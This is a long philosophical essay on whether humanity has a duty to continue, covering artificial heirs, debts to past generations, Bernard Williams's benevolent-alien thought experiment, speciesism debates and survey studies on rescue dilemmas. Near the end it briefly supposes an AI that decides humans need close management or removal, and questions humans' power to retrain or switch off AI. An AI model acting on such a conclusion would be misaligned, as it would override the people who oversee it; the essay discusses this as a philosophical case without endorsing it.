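Artificial children who grew up speaking Welsh, and who joked and quarrelled in it, would probably keep the language alive in the way its speakers want, which a complete archive and a perfect translation program would not do. The Welsh words for hunger and hangovers would become historical, as some words do in every living language.

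Whether artificial children could continue a religious tradition depends partly on its rules about who can belong. Scheffler defines a tradition as a human practice for preserving what people value beyond the life of any one person or generation, and he thinks participants can see themselves as its custodians. A community that welcomes converts might admit artificial members, and if they practised sincerely, it would be hard to say that the tradition had stopped. Communities that pass membership from parent to child, or whose rites mark birth, coming of age and burial, would have to change more, and some would no longer recognise the result as their tradition.

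Danaher's artificial heirs are least suited to continuing a family. A family doesn't need a genetic link, as adoption shows, but parents want to bring someone up. Danaher thinks it an advantage that artificial offspring could come into the world as adults who needed no parents. He allows that they might be dependent at first but doesn't think this essential. He answers the objection that a child's vulnerability is part of what makes being a parent valuable by saying that artificial offspring would still face accidents, attacks and loss of power. But an adult who might lose power does not depend on anyone as a baby does. The last generation might have to choose between heirs fit to finish its science and heirs it could raise as its children.

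### Repaying the dead

In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2019), Kaczmarek and Beard argue that we owe it to past people to make their sacrifices worthwhile, a duty that might also bind the last generation. They direct this argument at philosophers who think that letting humanity die out would wrong nobody if everyone agreed to it. In their main example, Michael gives part of his liver to Jeff, a stranger, which shortens Michael's own life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. Most people feel that Jeff has wronged Michael, even though Michael had no duty to help and Jeff promised him nothing. On their account, if someone makes a great sacrifice beyond the call of duty, reasonably judging that it will enable another person to achieve a greater good, we wrong the one who made the sacrifice if we fail to promote that good.

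Finneron-Burns replied in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021) that it is unclear what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice. She also objected that the argument assumes, without support, that we benefit people by bringing them into existence, and she denied that we betray the trust of people with whom we never agreed on anything. If someone gives their neighbours a million dollars, hoping that they will pay for their children's education, and the neighbours spend it on a new kitchen, she thinks they have not betrayed the giver's trust.

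Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, think they have, though perhaps with good enough reason, since going without the kitchen would be a sacrifice for them. In their view, the giver trusts the recipients to respond to moral reasons rather than to carry out her wishes. They also reject any sharp line between sacrifices that were worthwhile and those that were not. A sacrifice can always become more worthwhile, and whether we must make it so depends on how much difference we could make, what we would have to sacrifice, and how well the burden fits what we would be willing to bear anyway. They assume that a good life benefits the person who lives it, but they do not claim that this gives us a moral reason to create people. They think the moral reason comes from the dead, who would have a complaint against us if we wasted what they gave.

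We might repay this debt by making machines, though strictly the machines could not repay it themselves, because the debt is ours. This looks fairly easy on Kaczmarek and Beard's account, because repayment depends on how much good comes of the sacrifice. They mention Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, who disobeyed orders and helped avert nuclear war. A flourishing society of conscious machines in the world they saved would make their choice more worthwhile than an empty planet would. Smallpox eradication, another of their examples, would not directly benefit machines, which could not catch the disease, but it saved people without whom the machines might never have been built.

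But a woman who went hungry so that her children could go to school very likely cared who benefited, and someone who wants human heirs will say that she did not do it for robots. Kaczmarek and Beard cannot easily agree, since they set aside the wishes of the dead in order to answer the point about trust. If her wishes did bind us, we would have to explain why the hopes of someone who never consulted us should have such authority. There may be a middle position, in which artificial heirs might reduce what we owe the woman without eliminating it. If Jeff had drunk himself to death but left a fortune to a hospital, some good would have come of Michael's gift, but not the good for which he gave up ten years, and he would still have a complaint. In a world where nobody can have human children, reducing what we owe would be the best that anyone could do.

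### A reason or a duty

Handfield argues that our strongest reasons to delay extinction are partial because of who gains from the delay. If people who would have been the last generation have successors, their projects can go on. The successors may become the last generation instead, but they cannot complain that the delay made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed. So at every stage someone has a reason to delay extinction, and nobody has this kind of reason against it. But a medieval farmer has much less at stake in whether humanity survives the next century than people trying to cure a disease in that century.

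But a strong reason need not be a duty. If a novelist abandons her book because nobody will be left to read it, she wrongs no one. Scheffler says that our dependence on future people offers us "welcome opportunities" to help them, where we might have expected burdensome obligations. In *Meaning and Value Across the Generations*, he presents such reasons as a support for moral motivation, which alone may be too weak to make people deal with climate change or nuclear weapons. Danaher's reason for building artificial offspring is also prudential.

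Attachments and projects can still create duties between people who are alive together. If some members of the last generation wanted to build heirs and others destroyed their workshop for no good reason, the builders would have a serious complaint. They might also be entitled to some help, if providing it would not burden the others much. But the others owe this duty to the builders, who can release them from it. If everybody preferred to live out their days quietly, the duty would lapse.

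A debt to the dead would not lapse in that way, because the dead cannot release anyone. The same may be true of what custodians owe. Someone who accepts a library or a tradition from its previous custodians seems to owe them more than she would owe a stranger whose work she admired. If there is a duty of continuation in the infertile world, such a debt is its most plausible source. Even then, under Kaczmarek and Beard's conditions, the duty would not require frail and ageing people to spend their last resources on building successors.

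The last generation would not owe it to artificial heirs to create them, since there is no one to owe until they are built. But the heirs' interests still limit what the last generation may do. Handfield worries that people might rescue their own projects by creating successors whose lives were wretched. If that would harm the successors, and we may not harm innocent people for our own benefit, then extinction would be compulsory. Danaher's argument is open to this worry because it recommends making artificial offspring for what they would do for us. Human parents often have children for selfish reasons too, but they cannot design a child to want nothing except to complete their work. The heirs also could not go on forever. Danaher hopes they would last far longer than we could, but he also requires them to value things much as we do, so the last of them would have the same reasons for despair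 as James's characters.

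## Benevolent alien rulers and Bernard Williams's case for siding with humans

In *The Human Prejudice* (2006), the English philosopher Bernard Williams imagines wise and fair-minded aliens who study our history and conclude that this part of the universe would be better if they managed us closely or removed us. The aliens might therefore argue that humanity ought to end, which nobody does in James's infertile world. Williams sympathizes with the humans who resist, and he does not think they must first prove the aliens wrong.

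The essay began as a lecture late in Williams's life and appeared in a book after his death. It responds to the charge of speciesism and does not argue that we must continue humanity. But anyone who would regret the end of humanity even if admirable successors took over needs something like Williams's way of caring about human beings, which does not depend on their being better than the alternatives.

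### No cosmic point of view

Williams begins with the Renaissance, when nearly everyone assumed that human beings had a definite measure of importance in the scheme of things. Some writers celebrated human excellence, while Luther thought that human beings were hideously fallen but that their condition mattered so much to God that it led to the Incarnation. Williams argues that modern people who feel crushed by the size of the universe, such as Bertrand Russell, make the same assumption but think that the measure is very small. He also cites the philosopher Frank Ramsey's remark that the size of the universe impressed him less than it did his friends.

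People who feel this way think we have failed a test of cosmic significance, when there is no such test. If the universe has no point of view, it finds us neither trivial nor precious. Our activities can matter or fail to matter only from our own point of view, unless we one day meet other creatures whose view of us we could respect. Williams approves of Nietzsche's fable about clever creatures on a distant planet who invented knowledge and then died out, after which it was as though nothing had happened.

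The fable describes an extinction, so it bears on the duty to continue humanity. Jonas warned that morality would vanish from the world if we did. Williams would deny that this would make the world worse from any point of view outside ours. It doesn't follow that extinction would be acceptable, because a universe without a point of view can't be indifferent to it either. We can regard a future without people as terrible from our own point of view, and on Williams's account every judgement about it is made from some such point of view. Frick's argument can survive this if "final value" means that we have reason to value humanity for its own sake. It is harder to defend if "final value" means that humanity is valuable whether or not anyone exists to value it.

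### "It's a human being"

Someone might accept all this and still ask why we should favour humans. "She's one of us" sounds uncomfortably like "he's white", which is no reason to favour anyone.

Williams replies by looking at how racism and sexism have worked in practice. Few racists thought that merely mentioning someone's race was a reason for anything. They either discriminated without explanation or, when asked for one, made false claims about intelligence or morals that at least looked relevant. Our attitude to human beings follows neither pattern. We openly favour human rights, and if we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we send help for that reason alone, without citing language, literature or technology. Williams doubts that citing them would help, since it is hard to see why our having literatures should settle which animals we may eat. We could say that it is simply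 better for culture to flourish than for insects to go on doing the remarkable things they do, but "simply better" relies on the cosmic scale again.

He admits that favouring humans could still be a prejudice despite this difference, since a critic could say that it runs so deep that we cannot even invent excuses for it. He adds that the two cases also differ because other animals cannot ask us to justify ourselves, so the only question we face about them is how we should treat them, whereas a white man who thought this was the only question about black people would already be prejudiced.

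The argument also affects the "person" reading of the duty. Peter Singer, the utilitarian philosopher best known for defending animals, thinks killing a human being is especially serious because most humans are persons, self-aware beings who see themselves as existing over time. On this view, we must ask whether each individual is a person. Williams asks why self-awareness should matter morally when being human does not. If it matters because we value it, being human should matter too, since we also care about human beings. If it matters because the world is simply better for containing self-aware creatures, the answer relies on the cosmic scale again.

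Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, concludes that people who rely on personhood are on the same footing as those who rely on humanity, and have let theory persuade them otherwise. So a philosopher who says that self-aware machines would be as good as human descendants, because personhood is what matters, has to justify that view as much as one who disagrees. This helps the species and lineage readings only by putting them level with the others. Grau thinks Williams has no real argument against someone who, on reflection, values self-awareness and rationality but not humanity as such.

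Utilitarians often appeal to an ideal observer, a being who knows about all the suffering in the world and takes it all on equally. Williams argues that this would be an unendurable nightmare. If we grasped it even for a moment and acted on it, we would annihilate the planet if we could. Singer and the bioethicist Julian Savulescu object that the observer would also notice happiness. Grau replies that no sane person who took on all that torment would find much consolation in the pleasures. He compares the observer with Alyosha in *The Brothers Karamazov*, who would refuse to create a happy world if doing so required torturing one small child.

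Grau's comparison is weaker than it looks because, as he recognises, choosing not to create a world is different from destroying one, and our world is full of people who want to go on living. An observer could also count suffering accurately without going mad. But Williams is right that impartial concern for welfare does not guarantee humanity a future, because our survival would then depend on the result of the welfare calculation.

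### The visitors

Williams approaches his hardest case through easier ones. If aliens come to destroy us, as in the film *Independence Day*, we defend ourselves, and he thinks it would be crazy to debate their rights. Aliens who help us in ways we recognise as help are no problem either. He then imagines aliens whose faces seethe with what look like worms, but who turn out to be benevolent and only want to live with us, rather closely. A philosopher might point out that their kindness is morally significant and their appearance is not. But Williams then supposes that they also hope, without aggression, to make the whole world more disgusting by our standards.

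Williams next imagines visitors who are moderately good-looking, very reasonable, and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have learned from experience that too much cultural independence or insistence on one's own species leads to instability and destruction. So they will painlessly remove our prejudices and as many of our cultural peculiarities as they need to. Williams asks whether the opponents of speciesism would want to join them on principle, rather than just because resistance was hopeless.

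Williams expects people to divide into collaborators and resisters, and suspects that the utilitarians will collaborate. The resisters will organise under a slogan such as "Defend humanity". He compares them to a human group, such as the Basques, defending its identity against another group that wants to dominate or absorb it. Basque separatists think their cause is ethical, but the ethical concept involved is loyalty to their people, or identity with them, rather than "Basque" itself. Similarly, the resisters' ethical concept is loyalty to their species.

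Williams's main claim about the fantasy is that we already have this concept. We use it whenever we give human beings special consideration because they are human. We have never had to spell it out, because no other creature we know of can reflect on its membership of a species and treat that as a reason. The concept also explains why we don't check each person against a list of qualifications.

The collaborators have a serious argument. They must give reasons that other humans can understand, but those reasons need not be ones that only humans could accept, just as a Basque who favours assimilation need not argue from Basque culture. They can appeal to principles that any rational being could share, including the aliens. These principles might not settle how two such different species should live together, and the best outcome might be a non-aggression pact. But if the two must live together,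 and the aliens know that tolerating our prejudices leads to injustice, the shared principles will require the collaborators to give up those prejudices.

Williams then supposes that the aliens, still benevolent and far-sighted, decide that our prejudices are beyond reform and that things will never improve here until we are gone. He claims only that the aliens might decide this and that the collaborators might agree. If the collaborators hesitated, they could not rule out that their hesitation was, by their own standards, one more self-serving prejudice. He thinks the only question left would then be "Which side are you on?"

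The question follows from Williams's rejection of the cosmic point of view. Asking which species deserves to prevail assumes a standpoint above both, and he has argued that there isn't one. Someone who insists on a justification that the aliens would also accept has already agreed to abandon humanity if the justification fails. He warns that people who hope to justify every aspect of human life in this way will end up either deceiving themselves or hating humanity. Singer answers the question by saying he would be on the side that does what is right.

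But loyalty may not be the only reason to resist. People who want to live can object to being killed whatever species they belong to, and a morality that protects individuals will support their objection. Under Scanlon's contractualism, the victims could surely reject a principle that let the powerful improve their surroundings by killing peaceful people. The removal case is therefore most damaging to utilitarianism, which gives individuals no firm protection.

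Aliens who only want to manage us are a better test of loyalty, especially if we change the story so that they ask permission first. If they offer painless assimilation to anyone who wants it, and nearly everyone accepts, nobody has died or been forced. A resister who still thinks something has gone badly wrong must care about the human way of life itself, not just the people who live it.

### Two defences of the essay

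The philosopher Cora Diamond thinks that critics including Singer and Jeff McMahan have misunderstood Williams's essay. She explains it by connecting it to the rest of his ethics, including his criticisms of moral theory.

In *Bernard Williams*, a memoir of his doctoral supervisor, McMahan recalls that Williams always disparaged vegetarians. McMahan never dared to ask why, and assumed there must be good reasons. When he finally read Williams's essay on siding with humans, he took it to be the missing defence of harming and killing animals, based on loyalty to the species, but concluded that such loyalty could not justify either.

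His interpretation doesn't fit the text well, though those conversations make it understandable. Williams says that concern for animals is itself part of a humane outlook, and that opponents of speciesism quite often have a point about particular policies but are wrong about the framework in which they condemn them. A reader who expects a moral theory will look for a principle for what we may do to animals, and will find a poor one. Williams's aim was to show that people who care about human beings as such are not making a mistake. In a summary in *The Human Prejudice*, the University of Oregon's notice for the lecture, he said that it was his opponents' view that "involves an attempt to project human attitudes onto the universe".

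Grau's reconstruction of the argument starts from the claim that our ethics comes from us, so it is no surprise that much of it is about us. He stresses that this connection is not necessary, since creatures like us might have cared about other things, but a contingent fact about us can still be a deep one. When critics demand a justification for favoring humans, we naturally offer language or culture, but we probably value these in large part because they are ours. The same difficulty applies to the capacities on the critics' own list. The argument ends with the aliens, and Grau asks whether anyone who claims to do without the human prejudice can justify resisting them without relying on it. He thinks Savulescu fails this challenge because he defends resistance partly by appealing to self-interest, which means setting morality aside.

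Grau ends by suggesting that the two camps differ in sensibility. One is ready to revise ordinary attitudes when they conflict with a theory, while the other is more inclined to doubt the theory. Patrone (2013), in *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’*, also tries to explain why transhumanists such as Savulescu find Williams so misguided. They tend to think that species membership has no moral relevance at all.

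### A permission or a duty

On the most cautious reading, the essay defends only a right to prefer our own kind. Williams says that when we favour human beings, we need only be showing that they matter more to us than other creatures do. He calls loyalty to the species a coherent idea and allows that people may argue about its merits. Grau prefaces his article with a remark from another of Williams's essays, that philosophy can liberate people by showing them they have a right to a conception that a simpler theory had condemned. We may have a right to keep a conception without being obliged to act on it. Grau also distinguishes showing that being human counts morally from saying when it counts and how much.

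But loyalty is more than preference, because it can be betrayed. Someone who owes loyalty to their home town may let it down by moving away, even though moving would be fine if they merely preferred living there. Williams's word "collaborators" also implies that loyalty is owed, since it usually describes people who have betrayed their own side. His burning building example involves a duty too, because we expect the fire brigade to save the people inside whether or not it is fond of human beings.

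But the people in the building already exist. Loyalty to them gives us a reason to rescue them, and later perhaps to nurse them, but no reason to create anyone. Stronger versions of the view have the same problem. Kieran Setiya argues in *Humanism* (2019) that human beings have rights against us that other animals lack, and that this view respects the equal worth of people born with severe cognitive disabilities. People who never exist, though, have no rights that anyone could violate. Williams's loyalty can support a duty to continue humanity only if it is loyalty to something that outlasts its present members.

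A people such as the Basques can lose its culture without anyone dying, as its members gradually take up another language and other customs. Those who resist assimilation want their language and way of life to go on, which means wanting children to learn them. If loyalty to our species is like this, it includes wanting more human generations, and someone who carelessly let the species end would have failed in that loyalty.

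The comparison also affects what we would have to continue. A separatist would take little comfort in the survival of everyone of Basque ancestry if nobody spoke Basque or remembered anything about the Basques. Similarly, someone loyal to humanity could hardly be satisfied if the managing aliens kept *Homo sapiens* healthy and numerous but removed everything distinctive about human life. So although Williams writes of loyalty to one's species, his analogy supports the lineage reading better than the species reading.

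It is unclear whether everyone would have this duty. Williams held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to it from motives they already have. Grau points out that these motives include loyalties, commitments and habits of feeling as well as present desires, and that imagination can take a person far from their starting motives. Someone who claims not to care about future generations might discover, by thinking about a world like James's, that much of what they care about depends on those generations. They would then have had a reason to care all along. But someone whose motives could not lead them to care would have no reason to, and Williams would not call them irrational. The essay therefore supports at most a reason that very many people share. McMahan also thinks that shared species membership is among the weakest relationships that can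 justify partiality.

### When nobody invades

Suppose there are no aliens, and everyone alive freely decides not to have children. The last people live comfortably and die in old age. The question "Which side are you on?" seems not to apply here, because there is only one side. Loyalty to one's fellow humans might even mean respecting their decision. Nietzsche's clever creatures also die out without anyone attacking them, and Williams retells the fable without suggesting that they failed in a duty.

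On the other hand, loyalty to a culture does not end when its enemies go away. A language can die because parents stop speaking it to their children, even if no one suppresses it. Someone who loved the language would have as much reason to teach it to their grandchildren as they would under persecution, and perhaps more, since indifference gives people nothing to rally against. If humanity were threatened by indifference to having children, a loyal person might likewise feel bound to do something about it.

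The essay is most relevant to why the last generation stops having children. If people stop because an impartial calculation has persuaded them that the world would be better without human beings, they have reached the same conclusion as the aliens, and Williams's warning about self-hatred applies to them as much as to the collaborators. But if they stop because they are tired, or because each of them prefers a life without children, they have not judged humanity by an outside standard, and the essay gives no grounds for condemning them.

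Even the first group may have a defence. Some of them might want to leave the Earth to other animals out of compassion for those that humans have mistreated. Williams describes compassion for animals as a human disposition and thinks we have reason to extend it. If he objected that they were judging humanity by a standard from outside human life, they could answer that they were acting on one of the best parts of human life, and his essay gives him no obvious reply. So the essay argues against one motive for letting humanity end. A duty to prevent that ending, whatever the motive, would need other support, such as Scheffler's link between valuing a thing and wanting it to last, or a debt to the dead.

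### Whether AIs are invaders or some of us

Aliens who arrive by spaceship are clearly not human. AI systems are harder to classify, because humans build them and language models learn from an enormous quantity of human writing. If a conscious AI of this kind outlived us, someone loyal to humanity could see its survival as a defeat or as a kind of success, depending on whether it was one of us.

The most direct argument that AIs are outsiders appeals to feeling. According to *The human biological advantage over AI* (2025), AI systems cannot understand the true meaning of fear, joy, suffering and love, and so will never develop the ethical systems that the future requires. A being without any of these feelings would miss most of what Williams's resisters want to defend. But the claim that every AI must lack them depends on a disputed theory of what minds need, and functionalists would reject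 it. The paper also describes humans as beginning to take up a "critically required role" as caretakers of the universe. This is very close to the celebratory humanism that Williams thought we should give up, so the paper could not easily draw on him for support.

A better argument for regarding some AIs as invaders doesn't rely on a premise about feelings. Williams's aliens are a threat because of what they propose to do, and they would be one even if they had been born on Earth, since people from the same country can be on opposing sides, as in a civil war. An AI that had read everything we had written and concluded that we needed close management, or removal, would be a threat for the same reason. Its knowledge of us would make it more like the aliens, who also understand our history.

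The argument that AIs could be some of us starts from the ordinary meaning of "human". Savulescu imagines discovering that half of the people we know are made from silicon instead of carbon. He thinks we would not much mind, and infers that species membership cannot be what matters to us. But Grau thinks we would still regard both halves as human, and concludes that the concept we care about is an everyday one that existed before anyone knew about genes. Timothy Chappell would say instead that we had recognised a second species of moral persons. Grau doubts that the difference matters much, and on either view being made of silicon would not exclude anyone.

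The silicon people in this story are our neighbours and relatives, though, and have always lived as we do. Chappell describes a species, in the everyday sense, as a population with a common genetic heritage, physiology and way of behaving. An artificial child who grew up in a household, like Lal in Danaher's example, would have a much better claim to be one of us than a language model, which uses our words but doesn't live as we do.

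Williams's cultural analogy is more favourable to AIs than his talk of species. People can join a culture they were not born into, and a newcomer who learns Basque and brings up children in it may do more for the language than someone with Basque grandparents who never speaks it. Williams mentions that the analogy fails in one respect, since human groups can merge by having children together and we could not do this with extraterrestrials. We could not do it with AIs either, but they can adopt our outlook, including our partiality. *AI's Innate Bias Against Animals* (Nautilus, 2025), which Singer co-wrote, argues that chatbots and robots are a setback to animal welfare. Systems that have absorbed the human prejudice seem unlikely to oppose it. Still, sharing our partiality is not enough to make an AI one of us, since a sheepdog may also favour its own people.

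AIs also weaken one of Williams's replies to the comparison with racism. He said that other animals cannot ask us to justify ourselves. An AI can, although it may only be repeating what it was trained to say. If it was conscious and meant the question, "because you're not human" would sound much more like the answers that racists gave. Williams had also noticed that critically minded people tend to distrust group loyalty in dominant groups and to support it, up to a point, in subordinate ones. Humans would be the subordinate group under alien rulers or an AI government, but at present they are the dominant one, since they own the AI systems and can retrain them or switch them off. "Defend humanity" could be the slogan of people resisting a machine that wanted to manage them, or of people who did not want to hear a machine's reasonable complaint.

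## Whom to rescue from a fire, and whether favouring humans is a prejudice

Suppose a fire has trapped a human and a chimpanzee, and a rescuer has time to save only one. The human has a severe cognitive disability and the chimpanzee is exceptionally gifted, so they have similar minds, with a few words, some sense of self and the same capacity for pain and grief. The rescuer knows neither of them, and nobody is waiting outside for either. Most people would save the human and, if asked why, would say that she is human. Williams thought this reason needed no further justification. His opponents think it is a prejudice, and if they are right, it is hard to see how a duty to continue humanity could rest on our being human.

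*Humans first* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) begins with a rescuer who comes out of a burning building holding a cat when they could just as easily have saved a person. The psychologists say that most of us would find this choice unintelligible. But we may object because a person normally has much more to lose than a cat, so ordinary fires don't settle whether favouring humans is a prejudice. If the two had equal minds, only species would be left to explain a preference for the person.

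### Singer's charge

Richard Ryder, a clinical psychologist in Oxford, thought of the word "speciesism" in his bath in 1970, as Hopster recounts in *Science and Speciesism* (2022). Ryder argued that "race" and "species" are both vague terms for sorting living creatures, largely by how they look, and that people who discriminate on either basis make the same mistake. Singer made the word famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975), which defined it as a prejudice in favour of the interests of one's own species and against those of others.

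Singer's principle is that we should give similar interests equal weight, whoever has them. This does not require equal treatment, since a dog could not use a vote. He also thinks that death is a greater loss to a being who is aware of existing over time, so he can justify saving an ordinary person before a cat. But if the human and the chimpanzee in the fire have equal minds, they have the same interests, and on Singer's principle they have an equal claim to rescue.

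Carl Cohen, who defended experiments on animals, replied that the comparison with racism fails because species obviously differ in morally important ways and races do not. Hopster points out that Singer can accept this, because his principle applies only where interests are alike. Cohen's reply therefore applies to most real fires but not to this one, where the interests at stake are alike.

McMahan objects to Williams on different grounds. He agrees that special relationships can give us reasons, since he has a much stronger reason to protect his own child than a stranger's. If belonging to the same species is such a relationship, it might give the rescuer a reason to save the human, but it would not make harming the chimpanzee much less wrong. McMahan says it would be absurd to think his reason not to kill a child would be much weaker if the child were not his. He also thinks some relationships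 give us only weak reasons. We have hardly more reason to help an unknown fellow citizen than an unknown foreigner, and he counts shared species, like shared race, among these weak relationships.

Grau claims only that being human is one legitimate consideration among others, and in an exact tie even a very weak consideration would be enough to decide whom to rescue. But if two strangers were in equal danger and a rescuer picked one because he was white, we would not excuse the choice as a harmless tie-breaker. Anyone who thinks that choosing someone because she is human is different has to explain why.

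### Savulescu's complaints and Grau's replies

Williams claimed that racists usually make excuses for their preference, while people who favour humans rarely do. Savulescu objects that this difference is accidental. Racists could have treated "he's white" as a complete reason, and people who favour humans could have offered bad excuses, such as that only humans have souls. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes actually work, and did not say they had to work that way. He adds that our concern for humans is at least as basic as anything we could cite in its support.

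Grau is right about what Williams meant, but his reply is of limited help in the fire case. A racist in Savulescu's imagined world could also say that his loyalty was too basic to need support, and we would not accept that as a justification.

Savulescu complains most often that species membership is arbitrary, a point Grau finds at least six times in one essay. Savulescu argues that being human only means having certain chromosomes or being able to interbreed with certain creatures, and that neither matters morally, whereas being conscious or rational does. Grau replies, as he does about the silicon people, that this is the biologist's concept of a human, not the everyday one. He quotes the philosopher Raimond Gaita, who holds that our idea of humankind grows out of how we respond to one another and has little to do with genetics.

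François Jaquet, who opposes speciesism, gives Grau some unintended support in *Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really* (2025). He discusses two cases invented by Travis Timmerman. A baby called Anomaly looks human and has human parents, but a huge mutation has made her genetically a different species. Irene, a disabled woman, has human DNA, but a doctor's chemicals have made her look like a dog. Timmerman thinks that any biological definition of "human" excludes one of them, and that people would drop their speciesism on realising this. Jaquet expects that people would instead insist that both are human and that the definitions are wrong. If Jaquet is right, the concept that Savulescu has shown to be arbitrary is one that few people use. But a concept that depends on our responses also has a weakness, because people have often failed to respond to other human beings as human.

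Savulescu's remaining objection is to Williams's theory that our reasons depend on the motives we already have. On this theory, he argues, parents who did not care about their children would have no reason to. In his view, pain gives us a reason to relieve it because pain is bad, whether or not we mind. Grau stresses how far deliberation can change our motives, and argues that the dispute does not decide the issue in any case. If some reasons are independent of our motives, a reason to care about human beings could be one of them, and an argument that parents have such a reason to care about their children would probably resemble an argument that we all have one to care about human beings.

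Savulescu appeals to what we do instead of arguing that personhood provides reasons of this kind. We disconnect the feeding tubes of patients in a permanent vegetative state, so he thinks we must value persons and not human beings as such. Grau replies with Cora Diamond's example that we don't eat our dead, and Elizabeth Anderson's point that a human child has a right to learn a language, while even the cleverest chimpanzee does not. These practices show that Savulescu has misdescribed what we value, but not that we are right to value it. McMahan, whom Grau quotes, admits that a theory based on individual capacities has trouble justifying our treatment of the dead, and asks whether this counts against the theory or against the practices.

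### Kagan's alternative and Jaquet's criticism

The philosopher Shelly Kagan thinks Singer is wrong about why we favour humans. According to *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering*, an Oxford blog's report of one of his lectures, Kagan began to doubt Singer's view while teaching it. He asks us to imagine Superman dying of exposure to Kryptonite. Superman is not human, but we don't think this makes his death matter less. Kagan concludes that we care about persons, meaning rational and self-aware beings, whatever their species.

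But some humans are not persons in this sense, and most of us think they matter more than animals do. Kagan therefore extends special concern to "modal persons", beings who are persons or could have been. If neither the human nor the chimpanzee in the fire was fully a person, Kagan could still say the rescuer should save the human, provided she could have been one.

This makes her claim depend on the cause of her disability. Jaquet imagines Grace, whose embryo developed wrongly, and Jane, who has an equally severe disability with a genetic cause. On this view, Grace should count for much more because she could have been a person and Jane could not. Kagan accepts this result, but nobody Jaquet asked agreed. McMahan argues in *On ‘Modal Personism’* (2015) that although a person can survive a devastating brain injury, it does not follow that a person could have come into existence in a body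 that never had the genes for a person's brain. Jaquet also imagines that by 2040 a gene therapy could make any fish rational and self-aware. Every fish would then be a modal person, even if it had not been treated.

Kagan offers another version, on which a being counts for more if typical adults of its species are persons. This version would protect Jane. Singer replied in *Why Speciesism is Wrong* (2016) that natural law ethicists had long held this view and critics had already written extensively about it.

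Jaquet also denies that the Superman example clears us of speciesism. He compares us to Barb, who is rude to black people but insists that she isn't racist because she has nothing against Asians and Latinos. Barb is obviously racist, and we could likewise be speciesist while making an exception for Superman.

Jaquet rejects the defence that we use species only as a rough guide to personhood, as an airline might use a pilot's age as a rough guide to eyesight. He imagines glasses that make persons glow and that identify them more reliably than species does. If we cared only about personhood, we would buy the glasses and start treating humans who did not glow as we now treat pigs. He finds it incredible that we would do this, and concludes that our talk of reason and self-awareness is mostly an after-the-fact excuse. *Indirect Defenses of Speciesism Make No Sense* (Jaquet, 2024) turns this into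 a general principle that a feature can justify discriminating only on the basis of that feature. If intelligence matters, for example, it justifies favouring intelligent beings, but not favouring humans because they tend to be intelligent.

The principle is convincing, but it works only against people who justify favouring humans by citing something other than their being human. Williams cites nothing else, so Jaquet still needs the comparison with racism to argue against him.

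Kagan's view bears on our successors, since it implies that a planet of Supermen would contain as many persons as a planet of humans. *Artificial Persons* (2026) goes further, using the political philosopher John Rawls's account of persons as beings with a sense of justice and a conception of what is good in life. An AI could in principle have both without being sentient, so the rescuer might have to treat a robot that felt nothing as a person. Anyone who finds this hard to accept probably thinks that experience matters as well as personhood.

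### What people say they would do

Caviola and colleagues tested these explanations in six studies. They recruited 2,217 Americans online and kept 1,919 after removing those who failed checks on attention or understanding. Participants typically read that two individuals needed urgent help and that they could help only one. They then rated which choice was ethically right on a scale from 1 to 7, with the midpoint for those who thought the choices equally right or would toss a coin. To separate the effect of species from that of intelligence, the team described some chimpanzees as having mental abilities equal to or greater than the humans'. It also invented an alien species, the Atlans.

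| Human compared with | Save the human | No preference | Save the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee, both with very limited minds | 77.2% | 20.4% | 2.4% |
| Chimpanzee with a better mind than a severely disabled human | 66.0% | 20.4% | 13.6% |
| Chimpanzee with an equal mind, at levels from animal to above human | 70.0% | 26.9% | 3.1% |
| Chimpanzee with a better mind, at levels up to above human | 53.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |
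| Atlan, from a species typically as intelligent as ours | 55.1% | 36.4% | 8.6% |
| Atlan, from a species typically as limited as monkeys | 60.2% | 32.0% | 7.7% |
| Monkey | 85.3% | 8.4% | 6.3% |

The last three rows average four dilemmas in which the individuals' abilities varied. Whether most Atlans were intelligent made no significant difference, which is evidence against the view that people judge an individual by what is typical of its species. The individual's own intelligence mattered somewhat, but far less than being human did. Participants also cared more about differences in intelligence between chimpanzees than between humans. When the choice was between two humans with limited minds, 67.2% had no preference. Few of them would accept Savulescu's conclusion that cleverer people have a greater right to live.

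Jaquet cites the Atlan case as evidence against Kagan because most participants saved the human. This evidence is weaker than he suggests, because the 55.1% who did so were not statistically distinguishable from half. Kagan's description therefore fits a large minority, though it fits much less well in the chimpanzee case.

The team then changed the rescuer's species. When an Atlan had to choose between saving an Atlan and a human, 40.1% of participants thought it should save the Atlan, while 55.8% thought a human rescuer should save the human. Many people therefore seem to believe that everyone may favour their own kind, and some also seem to believe that humans are worth more. In the final study, 63.3% would help a human before an Atlan, but 35.1% would actively harm an Atlan to help a human. McMahan draws the same distinction between helping and harming. More participants would harm a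 monkey to help a human (57%), but more would also help a human before a monkey (81.8%), so the gap between helping and harming was about the same for monkeys as for Atlans.

Children favour humans less than adults do. In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021) gave 622 people, adults and children aged five to nine, dilemmas about whether to save humans or animals. The children often chose to save several dogs over one human, and many valued one dog's life as much as one person's, though they valued pigs less.

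Research on AI has not yet tested this choice so directly. In *Moral Concern for AI*, 498 Americans played a three-round game with OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. In each round they could harm it for a small bonus, which made it vividly simulate suffering, or refrain, which made it express gratitude. Most doubted that an AI could suffer, yet on average participants harmed it in only 1.4 of the three rounds. They may have held back out of concern for the AI, or only because they disliked watching it simulate pain. A review of earlier surveys in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) found that people give more moral consideration to AI systems that have experiences than to AI in general, but the difference is smaller than one might expect. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) warns that people might believe an AI was sentient and still give it little weight, as many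 do with animals. If people chose as they did with the Atlans, a small majority would leave an AI in the fire even if its mind equalled ours.

### From what people prefer to what is right

These results depend on what people said online about imaginary emergencies. Some participants may have been unable to imagine an intelligent monkey, or may have given the answer that sounded respectable. Even if the results are accurate, it is much harder to use them to show what we ought to do than to refute claims about what we believe, such as the claim that we use species only as a guide to intelligence.

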